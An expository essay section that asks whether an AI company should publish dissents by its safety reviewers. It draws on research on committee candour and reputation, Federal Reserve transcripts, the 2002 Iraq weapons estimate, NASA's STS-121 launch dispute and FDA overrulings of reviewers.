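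Even if exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, a company that cares only about its reputation may still prefer to conceal dissent. If disclosure would lower public trust by 4 points and exposure would lower it by 10, concealment loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. The argument from later discovery is therefore stronger for organisations whose employees are more likely to leak.

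### What carries over to an AI company

The experiments varied the description of a vote or of a group's unity, but did not show participants a dissenter's argument. They therefore tested the effect of disclosing something close to a vote count, and provide no direct evidence about signed dissents or unattributed minority views. A good argument might worry readers much more than the words "three to two", and a weak one might reassure them. None of the experiments compared a named dissenter with an unnamed one.

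People also judge court rulings and risk reports differently. A ruling settles a dispute, so it makes sense to ask whether the loser accepts it, but readers of a risk report have to decide whether to believe it. Someone who fears AI might be glad that a reviewer shared that fear and still think the company should not have released the model.

The effect of a split may depend on what readers assume about the panel. If they expect a company's employees to favour release, they may discount a unanimous finding of "very low" much as Votruba and Kwan's participants discounted a 9–1 vote. Visible dissent could then make the majority more believable by showing that the reviewers were free to disagree. This is a guess based on an experiment about a legislature, and dissent could instead make the majority less believable if readers concluded that even the company's own staff were alarmed.

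Results about environmental policy apply least well here, for much the same reason as the tobacco precedent. In both cases, dissent makes people less willing to act on a warning, while dissent from a finding that a model is safe is more likely to make them cautious. Caution has downsides too, but a company can't assume that the public is always better off trusting it.

Before choosing a policy, an AI company could run an experiment using an old risk report whose main predictions can now be checked. It could randomly assign readers to see the report's finding with different levels of disclosed dissent, then ask them to estimate the risk and rate the company. Comparing their estimates with what happened would show whether disclosure made them better informed, even if it also led them to rate the company lower.

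## Whether publication makes committee members more or less candid

Publishing dissent affects the people on the committee as well as its readers, because members know in advance that outsiders will learn what they did. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether an AI model is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

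0.7³ + (3 × 0.7² × 0.3) = 78.4%

If publicity makes two of the reviewers copy the chair, the committee is right as often as the chair is, 70% of the time. If publicity instead makes all three prepare better and reach 80% each, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The dispute about candour is largely about which effect is bigger.

Publication could lead reviewers to prepare better and also to copy the chair. If better preparation raised each reviewer's accuracy to 80% but two of them always copied the chair, the committee would be right 80% of the time, slightly more often than before. If preparation raised their accuracy only to 75%, the majority would be right 84.4% of the time when all reviewers judged independently. Publication would then make the committee less accurate than before only if the two reviewers copied the chair in more than about 64% of decisions.

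These figures assume that a reviewer who copies the chair contributes nothing. In a real committee, that reviewer might persuade the chair during the discussion and then cast the same vote. A unanimous vote can therefore reflect everyone's knowledge or only one person's, and researchers have to study discussions as well as votes to tell which.

### Why experts want to look united

Economists say that committee members have "career concerns" if they care what other people think of their ability. Visser and Swank (2005) used this idea in *On Committees of Experts* to explain why experts argue in private and agree in public. In their model, two experts decide whether to go ahead with a project. Each is either competent or incompetent but does not know which. A competent expert always reads the evidence correctly, while an incompetent one is right half the time.

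Two competent experts always agree in this model, so an outsider who sees them disagree knows that at least one is incompetent. Suppose the outsider initially gives each expert a 50% chance of being competent. That chance rises to 60% if the experts reveal that they agreed and falls to 33% if they reveal that they disagreed. Because the outsider never learns who was right, revealing a disagreement hurts both experts' reputations, and even the expert who lost the argument is better off hiding the disagreement.

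The same concern can distort the decision. Suppose the project looks unpromising, so the experts should go ahead only if both find evidence in its favour. An outsider who sees it go ahead will infer that they agreed and put each expert's chance of being competent at 60%. If they reject it, the outsider will put that chance at only 45%, because they may have disagreed. Experts who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve a project that one of them has good reason to doubt. They have this incentive even if they keep their votes and discussions secret.

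This account of reputation is less convincing where competent people often disagree. Two good researchers can interpret the same ambiguous safety test differently, and a sensible reader would not conclude that either was incompetent. A dissenter's prospects also improve if the truth is likely to come out, because a lone dissenter who proves right looks better than the majority.

Secrecy does not guarantee candour. Visser and Swank cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, a failed attempt by the United States to overthrow the Cuban government. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who advised President John F. Kennedy, later admitted that he had hesitated to object at private White House meetings because he feared the officials present would think it presumptuous of a college professor to challenge them.

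Levy's *Decision making in committees* (2007) showed that the effect of secrecy also depends on the voting rule. When a committee votes in secret, outsiders judge each member by the group's decision. In Levy's model, this pushes members further towards the decision the rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would. Publishing individual votes removes this pressure, so the committee passes more reforms. But Levy also found that a secret committee with the right voting rule can make better decisions than a public one.

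Suppose an AI company needs four of its five reviewers to approve a release. In Levy's model, secret votes would make the reviewers more reluctant to approve it. If the company instead needed four of the five to delay a release, secret votes would make them more reluctant to delay it. A company deciding whether to publish votes therefore needs to consider what happens if its reviewers fail to reach the required majority.

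### A laboratory test

Levy's committee members vote without talking to each other first, as do the experts in the "Anonymous Accountability" model. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) reports an experiment with 132 students in Zurich on what happens when members can talk.

In each round, two voters had to decide whether a hidden jar was blue or red, which had been determined by a coin toss. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of receiving a ball that was certain to match the jar's colour. Otherwise, the voter's ball was drawn from the jar and matched its colour only 55% of the time. Voters knew how reliable their own ball was, but not their partner's. They could tell each other which colour they had, then chat for 90 seconds before voting. The pair chose red only if both voted for it, so blue was the default.

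A third student, the observer, estimated how likely each voter was to have had the reliable ball. The voters' pay depended only on that estimate, so they earned nothing extra for choosing the right jar. Fehrler and Hughes varied how much the observer saw and recorded how often the pairs chose the wrong jar.

| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
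|---|---|---|---|
| The pair's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Publicity made pairs more likely to stay with the default, which reduced errors when the jar was blue and increased them when it was red. Both effects were large enough to be convincing. The rise in the overall error rate, from 27.0% to 33.3%, is less certain because it is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

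The conversations help explain why pairs found it harder to choose red. When the observer saw only the decision, 92% of voters said how reliable their ball was, and almost none lied. When the observer could also read the chat, only half said. Most of these voters claimed to have the reliable ball, and about half of those claims were false. A voter with an unreliable ball should have given way to a partner with a reliable ball of the other colour. When the chat was private, voters always gave way to a partner who claimed to have one. When the observer could read it, they did so less than half the time, partly because changing their vote would expose the weakness of their own information.

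When Fehrler and Hughes published only the votes, 19% of those with the reliable ball lied to their partner about its colour. They seem to have wanted to stand out from less well-informed partners. Fehrler and Hughes had expected no harm, because voters could still speak freely in private. The result is a warning to any company that plans to publish reviewers' votes but not their discussions. Reviewers who all have the same test results would find it harder to mislead each other, but one of them could still keep quiet about a flaw that the others had missed.

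Compared with secrecy, full publicity prevented 12.5 mistakes in every 100 rounds with a blue jar but caused 24.9 more in every 100 with a red one. Full publicity is therefore better for someone who thinks that wrongly leaving the default is more than twice as bad as wrongly keeping it. A company might well think this if its default is to hold a model back, since releasing a dangerous model could be far worse than delaying a safe one. If its default is to release, a public committee's reluctance to leave the default would let more dangerous models through.

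This is the opposite of Levy's prediction that publicity makes a committee readier to leave the default. In the experiment, secrecy let the two voters share what they knew and agree on red when the evidence supported it, which Levy's silent committee could not do. The harm from publicity also depends on members knowing how good their own information is. Fehrler and Hughes point out that if members did not know this, as in Visser and Swank's model, full publicity would work at least as well as secrecy. Members' reputations would depend on what they had already said in the discussion, so they would have no further reason to vote against the evidence.

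The students could not get a more reliable ball by working harder, so the experiment could measure how publicity affects candour but not whether it makes people prepare better.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on preparation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve (Fed). Seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks all join its discussions, but only twelve of the nineteen can vote at a time.

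Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They later recorded over the tapes, as members believed, but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and later applied the same rule to new meetings.

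Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had warned Congress that members would not risk voicing half-formed ideas if they expected publication. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction by comparing discussions before and after the change in October 1993, because the members had not chosen it and most had not expected it.

Official votes would have been a poor test of candour because they leave out most of the disagreement. Meade (2005) found in *The FOMC* that members disagreed with Greenspan about 30% of the time in discussions of short-term interest rates, but voted against the decision only 7.5% of the time. Roughly three out of four objections therefore never became a dissenting vote, even though the Fed published each member's vote.

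In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) examined 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal. Members did so less often after they learned about the transcripts. Meade and Stasavage concluded that publicity had made members more reluctant to dissent. But the economy and the committee's membership also changed during those years, so members may have had less to disagree about.

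In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tested whether publication made members prepare better as well as conform more. They measured what each member talked about using an algorithm that groups words by topic. They also separated members' prepared views on the economy, which came first in each meeting, from their responses to Greenspan's proposal for interest rates. Their main analysis followed the 19 people who were on the committee in October 1993.

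After the change, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The discussion became more like a series of speeches, much as Greenspan had predicted. Members also cited about 45% more numbers. Some of the fall in statements may not be real, because the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly and might have removed short interjections.

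Hansen and colleagues then compared newcomers with members who had about 20 more years of experience at the Fed. Anything that affected the whole committee, such as a recession, should largely cancel out. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they still have a reputation to build. They may also be less sure of their ability, which in many models makes people conform. The table shows how newcomers' behaviour changed after 1993 relative to veterans'.

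| Behaviour | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | 48% more | 78% more |
| Statements made | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in their prepared remarks and a narrower range when they responded to Greenspan, which suggests that they prepared more and debated less. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost none of these differences.

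The evidence that newcomers hid their disagreement is weaker. Their language in the policy discussion became about 3.5% more likely to indicate no dissent, but this result was not statistically significant when the algorithm sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40. When Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference could have been due to chance. The drop that Meade and Stasavage found across the whole committee may still be real, but it isn't clear that concern for reputation caused it.

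Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members took up topics that newcomers had raised, to judge whether preparation or conformity mattered more. Newcomers' influence, including over what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting, rose by about 2% to 12% after 1993, depending on the measure. They concluded that better preparation probably outweighed conformity. They did not claim that interest rate decisions improved, and a newcomer who reads out more data could change what members discuss without making their judgments more accurate.

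*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) used Fed deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how publicity affected the accuracy of members' policy recommendations. Its statistical model included each member's policy preferences, information and concern for reputation. The paper estimated that publicity reduced dissent but made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall. This advantage held in recessions but reversed in booms. Accuracy improved overall mainly because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their personal leanings towards higher or lower rates.

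If that is right, some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 was not worth keeping. But the estimate relies on the model to work out which policy was correct. The model also assumes that before 1993 outsiders saw only the committee's decision, although the Fed was already publishing individual votes.

Members may also have moved their candid discussions elsewhere. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (2007), Swank, Swank and Visser argued that a committee forced to publish transcripts will hold informal meetings beforehand, and presented supporting evidence from the Fed. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the other governors, leaving mainly the regional presidents, who do not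 seem to have had such visits. Their main results became stronger, so private conversations with Greenspan are unlikely to explain all of the change.

### Votes, reasons and whole discussions

The Fed already published its members' votes in 1993, so the change mainly shows what happens when a committee also publishes its discussions. It is weak evidence that a rule allowing signed dissents would silence anyone. Members write a dissent after thinking the matter through, whereas a transcript also preserves their guesses and mistakes. After the change, newcomers used more data and covered a wider range of topics in their prepared statements on the economy, which were the closest thing to a written opinion in the Fed's meetings.

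Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing members' prepared statements but keeping their unscripted discussion private. Their example is the Bank of England, whose nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets British interest rates. When they wrote, its members debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of their votes on the second. After Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed the bank's practices in 2014, the bank promised in 2015 to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first.

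A long delay protects members only partly. Fed transcripts stay private for five years, but members still changed how they spoke. After a delay that long, an AI company would probably have replaced the model under review.

The Bank of England, unlike the European Central Bank, publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and members still disagree openly. In August 2005 Mervyn King, then the bank's governor, lost a vote on interest rates by five to four. In August 2025 members split three ways and had to vote again to reach a majority. Since November 2025 the bank has published a short explanation from each member with the minutes, much as English judges still write separate opinions.

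In the early years of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, its members dissented about twice as often as the Fed's. Both central banks publish named votes, so publication alone cannot explain the difference. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) attributes the Fed's united front to the unusual power of its chair. A company that allowed signed dissents might therefore receive very few if one executive dominated its reviews.

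Warsh's work in London may influence the Fed too, because President Donald Trump chose him in January 2026 to be its next chair. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Ellen Meade, who studied the Fed's transcripts, expects him to seek more open debate at its meetings.

### The Federal Reserve's dissents of 2025 and 2026

The Fed's votes had become less united before Trump chose Warsh. In July 2025 two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted to cut interest rates when the majority left them unchanged, the first time in more than 30 years that two governors had dissented at the same meeting. In December the committee voted nine to three to cut rates. Stephen Miran, a governor, wanted a larger cut, while Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid, the presidents of the Chicago and Kansas City Reserve Banks, wanted no cut. In January 2026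 Miran and Waller voted for a cut when the majority again left rates unchanged.

More dissent does not necessarily mean more candour. In Visser and Swank's model, members want outsiders to think them competent, and dissent damages their reputations. But if one of those outsiders controls appointments and has announced which answer he wants, a member could gain by dissenting in his favour. Trump was publicly demanding lower rates, Waller was a candidate to become chair, and Miran had joined the Fed while on leave from a senior White House job. Nobody can tell from the votes whether this influenced anyone, though Schmid and Goolsbee, at least, voted against what the president wanted.

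The dissenters' reasons are more informative than their votes. Two days after the July meeting, Waller and Bowman published statements arguing that the job market was weakening. The same day, the government cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. The new figures supported their argument, whatever their motives were. If Waller and Bowman had disclosed only their votes, readers would have had little to judge them by except their careers and who had appointed them.

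## Whether published dissent improves accountability for risk

Waller and Bowman's argument about the job market was first tested on the day they published it. A dissent about safety may go untested for years, and often nothing happens to show who was right. Publishing it might still make officials decide more carefully, show who was responsible for overruling a warning, or help people learn from a mistake. Three American decisions are documented well enough to examine these benefits separately: an intelligence estimate before a war, a space shuttle launch and a drug approval.

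### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq, senators on the intelligence committee asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, for a National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons. An estimate gives the joint view of the US intelligence agencies. An agency that still disagrees at the end can attach a dissent in its own name, which readers with security clearance can see. Estimates commonly take months, but the agencies finished this one in a few weeks.

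Most of the agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. According to the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), their evidence included Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought it would use in centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) thought Iraq more likely wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large number Iraq was seeking, the way Iraq had tested them and how little Iraq had done to hide the purchase. INR also relied on Department of Energy experts, who had concluded that the tubes would work poorly in centrifuges.

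The Department of Energy agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted the programme, but thought the tubes probably had nothing to do with it. INR considered the tubes central to the case for a restart, so the majority included a department that rejected some of its most important evidence.

On 4 October 2002 the CIA released a 28-page public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). It was the public's only comprehensive look at the intelligence before the war, according to a press report that Global Policy Forum reposted. The table compares the dissents in the classified estimate with the white paper. The last column gives later findings by the Senate intelligence committee and United Nations inspectors, as *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported them.

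| Dissenting view | Classified estimate | Public white paper | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compelling case that Iraq has a full nuclear weapons programme | INR, with reasons | "Most analysts" think Iraq is restarting its programme | Inspectors found no evidence of a restart |
| The tubes are probably not for centrifuges | INR and the Department of Energy; INR gives reasons | "Some" specialists think so | The evidence pointed to rockets |
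| Iraq's new drones are mainly for reconnaissance | The Air Force's intelligence director, with a reason | "Most analysts" think they are for biological weapons | Most analysts had in fact thought they were for conventional missions |
| Reports that Iraq sought uranium in Africa are "highly dubious" | INR, in an annex | Neither the reports nor the dissent appear | Documents describing a deal with Niger were forgeries |

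The white paper disclosed that specialists disagreed about the tubes, but readers could not tell from the word "some" that the doubters included the department with the most nuclear expertise. On the drones, the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports the Senate committee's complaint that readers could not know that the agency with primary responsibility for analysing drone technology had disagreed. The dissenter's identity was a large part of the evidence in both cases.

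The CIA also removed doubts that all the agencies shared. The agencies admitted in the classified text that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons, then estimated a stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes. The CIA dropped the admission from the white paper and put the stockpile at "a few hundred" tonnes. It also cut phrases such as "we assess". Officials later told the committee they had done this "purely for stylistic reasons". Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, pointed out that all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous.

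David Kay, who led the search for weapons after the invasion, told PBS that the difference between the two versions was "practically trivial" because neither contained much substance. He had a point about the evidence, but voters who had seen the named dissents would at least have known which claims to question.

Members of Congress could read those dissents before they voted. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, read them and has said that the estimate moved him to vote against the war (NPR, 2007). But he was not a neutral reader. In an interview for Frontline's *Sen. Bob Graham*, he recalled that a general had told him in February 2002 that the government was already moving forces from Afghanistan to prepare for Iraq. Other senators, including John McCain, did not read the estimate. Hillary Clinton, who voted for the war, had not read it either, but said she had received thorough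 briefings and sought out dissenting opinions.

Graham had asked for a version of the estimate with only the secrets removed. Three days later he received the white paper instead, and secrecy rules prevented him from telling the public what it left out. Private disclosure to an overseer therefore informed a few people with a vote, but they could not explain their votes publicly.

The dissent on uranium did not reach the president. In January 2003 George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. That July, in the White House's *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003), Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said that neither she nor the president had known of any concern about the underlying intelligence. She called INR's objection a "standard INR footnote", 59 pages away from the main text. A week later,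 in the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), an official said that the two "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document".

Readers may well stop noticing dissents if an agency writes them constantly. Poor placement in the estimate explains only part of what went wrong, because its first paragraph directed readers to INR's broader dissent on the nuclear programme. People also reused the uranium reports without the objection to them. Kerr notes that the objection was missing from some later intelligence reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration. An organisation that wants a dissent to matter has to repeat it wherever it repeats the disputed claim.

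The White House official also defended leaving dissents out of speeches. He argued that if presidents had to include them, one who proposed a $20 billion tax cut would have to disclose that an adviser preferred $18 billion. The comparison is weak because the size of a tax cut is a choice, whereas Bush was presenting factual claims to the public as grounds for a war. The official's better argument was that the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, which gave policymakers a reason to worry about repeating the mistake. Bush could have made that case in public and disclosed INR's dissent alongside it.

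The White House declassified the key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion. Anyone could then compare them with the earlier public version, and the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the passages that the CIA had left out.

Even if the full intelligence estimate had been published in 2002, the public would have been badly misinformed. The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the key judgments contain no dissent from that claim. Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. The Senate committee blamed a "collective presumption" among intelligence officials that the weapons existed, which partly explains the lack of dissent.

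The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) includes nine signed "additional views" by senators. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. But in one of the additional views, three Democrats argued that officials had pressured analysts through public statements and repeated requests to revise their work.

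### Launching Discovery over two objections

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged the wing at launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the damage, but managers did not obtain them.

After the accident, NASA gave its engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from the managers who ran the shuttle programme. It later added a dissent procedure to its project management rules. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, followed by each side's position and reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Writing the agreed facts together should make it harder for either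 side to misrepresent the dispute.

NASA faced a serious dispute of this kind in June 2006, as it prepared the shuttle Discovery for mission STS-121. On Discovery's previous flight, its tank had shed a one-pound piece of foam. Engineers had since removed the part that shed it, but dozens of smaller foam pieces called ice/frost ramps remained. Some engineers wanted to classify the danger from these ramps as "probable/catastrophic". *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (Harwood, 2006) explains that this rating meant foam would probably break off with catastrophic results during the programme's 17 remaining flights.

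At the end of a two-day review, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. Harwood (2006) reports in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that both men added handwritten notes to the flight certificate. They still did not oppose the decision to launch, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. In a joint statement that NASA (2006) published, they wrote, "We believe that our crew can safely return from this mission."

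Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. He announced the decision himself and acknowledged "many different viewpoints", according to *STS-121 Crew To Fly July 1*. One of his reasons was that he did not accept the "probable/catastrophic" rating, as Harwood (2006) reports in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*. Griffin also argued that a long delay would leave NASA rushing later flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later.

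Readers needed the dissenters' reasons to understand their votes. Anyone who knew only that the safety chief had voted "no-go" would have thought Griffin was risking astronauts' lives against expert advice. The dissenters' notes showed that O'Connor and Scolese were mainly worried about losing the vehicle. Griffin had more right to accept that risk on NASA's behalf than a risk to the crew, though an emergency stay in the space station would hardly have been safe.

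O'Connor told reporters that he had voted against the launch partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Griffin, rather than his subordinates, was then responsible for accepting a risk that NASA had formally classified as unacceptable, and he couldn't later claim that nobody had warned him.

Documents NASA released from the review showed that the disagreement went beyond two senior officials. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a combined engineering group from three NASA centres, which warned that a "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program". If NASA had published only the two signed objections, readers would have underestimated how many of its engineers were worried.

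Scolese was satisfied with the process and thought everyone had felt free to speak. But he was one of the most senior people in the room, so his impression is weak evidence of how junior engineers felt.

### Overruled reviewers at the FDA

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose muscle because their bodies make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Sarepta Therapeutics developed the drug eteplirsen to help some of them make a shortened form of dystrophin. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering eteplirsen for accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug's effect on a measurement, such as a protein level, is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

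Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office responsible for the review, thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level of dystrophin for the drug to affect the disease. In the trial at the centre of the dispute, the average level rose from 0.16% to 0.44%. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, did not accept that there was a minimum. According to the Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, she thought it was enough that the drug had clearly increased dystrophin in some patients.

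When Woodcock decided to approve the drug, Unger appealed in a 27-page document, *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016). RAPS's *Sarepta wins controversial FDA approval* quotes him as saying that the FDA's neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology reviewers all thought Sarepta had provided no evidence that the drug worked at the dose it had studied. An outside advisory committee had also voted against the drug.

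The appeal went to a board led by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist. She reported to the commissioner, Robert Califf, in a memo titled *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). In September Califf let Woodcock's decision stand, and the FDA approved eteplirsen. It published the appeal, Borio's memo and Califf's reply with its files on the drug.

Outsiders learned from these papers about a consideration that would never have appeared in an approval letter. BioPharma Dive reports that Woodcock had warned colleagues that Sarepta would run short of money without the approval, and that members of the board were concerned about her interest in the company's finances. Califf examined her conduct and concluded that she had not given in to pressure from patients, the press or anyone else. Readers could compare his conclusion with the board members' concerns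 and decide for themselves.

The papers also showed that Califf had not settled the scientific argument. He said he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved, and that the record contained adequate evidence for Woodcock's conclusion. He also felt that a political appointee should not change her decision, according to CQ Roll Call's *After controversial drug decision, FDA tries transparency*. Politicians have good reasons to keep out of drug reviews, but Califf's deference meant that Unger's appeal against Woodcock was decided on Woodcock's own judgment, whereas Griffin had given his own view of the disputed risk.

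In 2025 the FDA again published a dispute between its reviewers and a superior, but this time the superior wanted tighter restrictions. Reviewers had planned to approve new COVID-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for everyone aged 12 and over (Marshall Independent, *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals*, 2025), and about 30 officials had signed off (Washington Examiner, *Top FDA official rejects COVID-19 vaccines, citing unknown risks*, 2025). Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, overruled them in May. The Novavax label, for example, covered only people aged 65 and over and others at particular risk from the disease.

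The FDA released the memos in July. In five pages, Prasad argued that COVID-19 had become less dangerous and that even rare harms from vaccination were now more likely to outweigh the benefits for people at low risk. WKOA's *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals* notes that senior officials rarely overrule reviewers this way. Because both arguments were public, doctors could tell that the restriction came from Prasad's judgment and not from the staff who had spent months on the data.

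Another overruling became public in June 2026 because a successor chose to write about it. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) describes a memo by Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre. Davis wrote that his predecessor, Tracy Beth Høeg, had repeatedly overruled career scientists to block an approval of Tzield, a diabetes drug, without documenting the evidence for her decisions. A rule requiring the FDA to publish reviewers' dissents would not have supplied the missing documentation. Outsiders also need the reasons of the official who overruled the reviewers, and the official must first record them.

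### What an outcome can prove

Discovery's safe return tells us very little about whether O'Connor and Scolese were right. They had predicted that the crew would get home. On the danger to the shuttle, suppose that "probable" meant a 50% chance of losing at least one vehicle in 17 flights. That works out at about 4% a flight, because 0.96¹⁷ is about 0.5. Suppose that people who rejected the rating put the risk at 0.5% a flight. Both sides would then have expected a safe flight. Someone who had thought each side equally likely to be right should afterwards put the chance that the dissenters were right at

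0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.995) = 49.1%

If NASA had flown all 17 missions with the same ramps and lost no shuttle, that chance would still be about 35%. The shuttles actually flew 20 more times without a loss, but NASA changed the ramps on later tanks, so those flights are a poor test of the original design.

An accident would have been much stronger evidence. If foam had destroyed Discovery, the same person should have put the chance that the dissenters were right at 89%. When a danger is rare, one disaster can strongly support a warning, while years of safety are only very weak evidence against it. Executives who overrule a safety warning and then see no accident can easily become too confident that they were right.

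A bad outcome does not prove that the dissenter reasoned well. The Senate committee warned in its report on Iraq that an analyst can do "meticulous and skillful analysis" and still be completely wrong, or do careless work and be right. Its staff tried to finish judging the prewar evidence before considering what investigators found after the war. INR's dissent on the tubes holds up well by this standard, because the committee concluded that information available to the agencies at the time had pointed to rockets.

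As with court dissents, the famous cases are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose an agency records 100 dissents and five prove right. If journalists write about four of those five and four of the other 95, half of the dissents the public has heard of will have been right. People who generalise from these cases would think dissenters were right ten times as often as they were.

A dissent can still be a useful warning even if dissenters are usually wrong. Suppose the same agency made another 900 judgments without a dissent, and nine of them turned out wrong. Its unanimous judgments would have failed 1% of the time and its disputed ones 5%. Although the dissenters were wrong in 95 cases out of 100, a judgment was five times as likely to fail when someone had dissented.

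Very little data exists to replace these invented figures. NASA, the FDA and the intelligence agencies have released records of individual disputes, but there seems to be no published count of how often their formal dissents proved right. To produce one, researchers would have to list every dissent, including the forgotten ones, and decide in advance what would count as being right. They would also have to follow similar undisputed judgments and have the outcomes scored by people who did not know which judgments had been disputed.

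Even a careful tally would miss some of the most valuable dissents, because an agency that acts on a good warning removes the evidence that it was good. If Griffin had grounded Discovery, nobody would have found out whether its foam would have caused a disaster. The record of overruled dissents could therefore look poor because managers had listened to the best ones.

Evidence may never settle some disputes. Prasad and his reviewers disagreed partly about how to weigh a small benefit against a rare and possibly unknown harm. Later data could show how many people the vaccines protected or injured, but not how cautious the FDA should have been.

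### Before and after the decision

None of these cases is strong evidence that publication improved a decision. Griffin heard the objections at the review and Califf read them during the appeal, so both would have known about them even if NASA and the FDA had published nothing. The public could read the shuttle dissents about two weeks before the launch, but learned which agencies had dissented on Iraq only after the invasion. The FDA published its disputes after it had acted, but the delay matters less for a drug because the agency can still change a label or withdraw an approval.

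Publication could still have influenced these decisions in advance, since Griffin knew that reporters would ask him why he had overruled his safety chief. But expecting such questions could also make an official too cautious. An official who overrules a published warning is easy to blame if the shuttle explodes, while patients who die because the FDA rejected an effective drug may never know that it would have worked. Officials who want to avoid blame might therefore follow a dissent even when the majority has the better argument.

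The evidence is stronger that publication makes responsibility clear. Outsiders know what Griffin, Woodcock and Prasad each decided, and over what objections. For Iraq, even the full estimate attributed the main nuclear judgment only to "most agencies". Nobody had to sign a statement explaining why INR was wrong, which made it harder to hold any one person responsible for rejecting its argument.

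Knowing who was responsible does not guarantee consequences. Tenet left the CIA in July 2004, the month the Senate committee published its findings, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. A published dissent gives legislators, journalists and employers better grounds for judging an official, but they still have to act on it.

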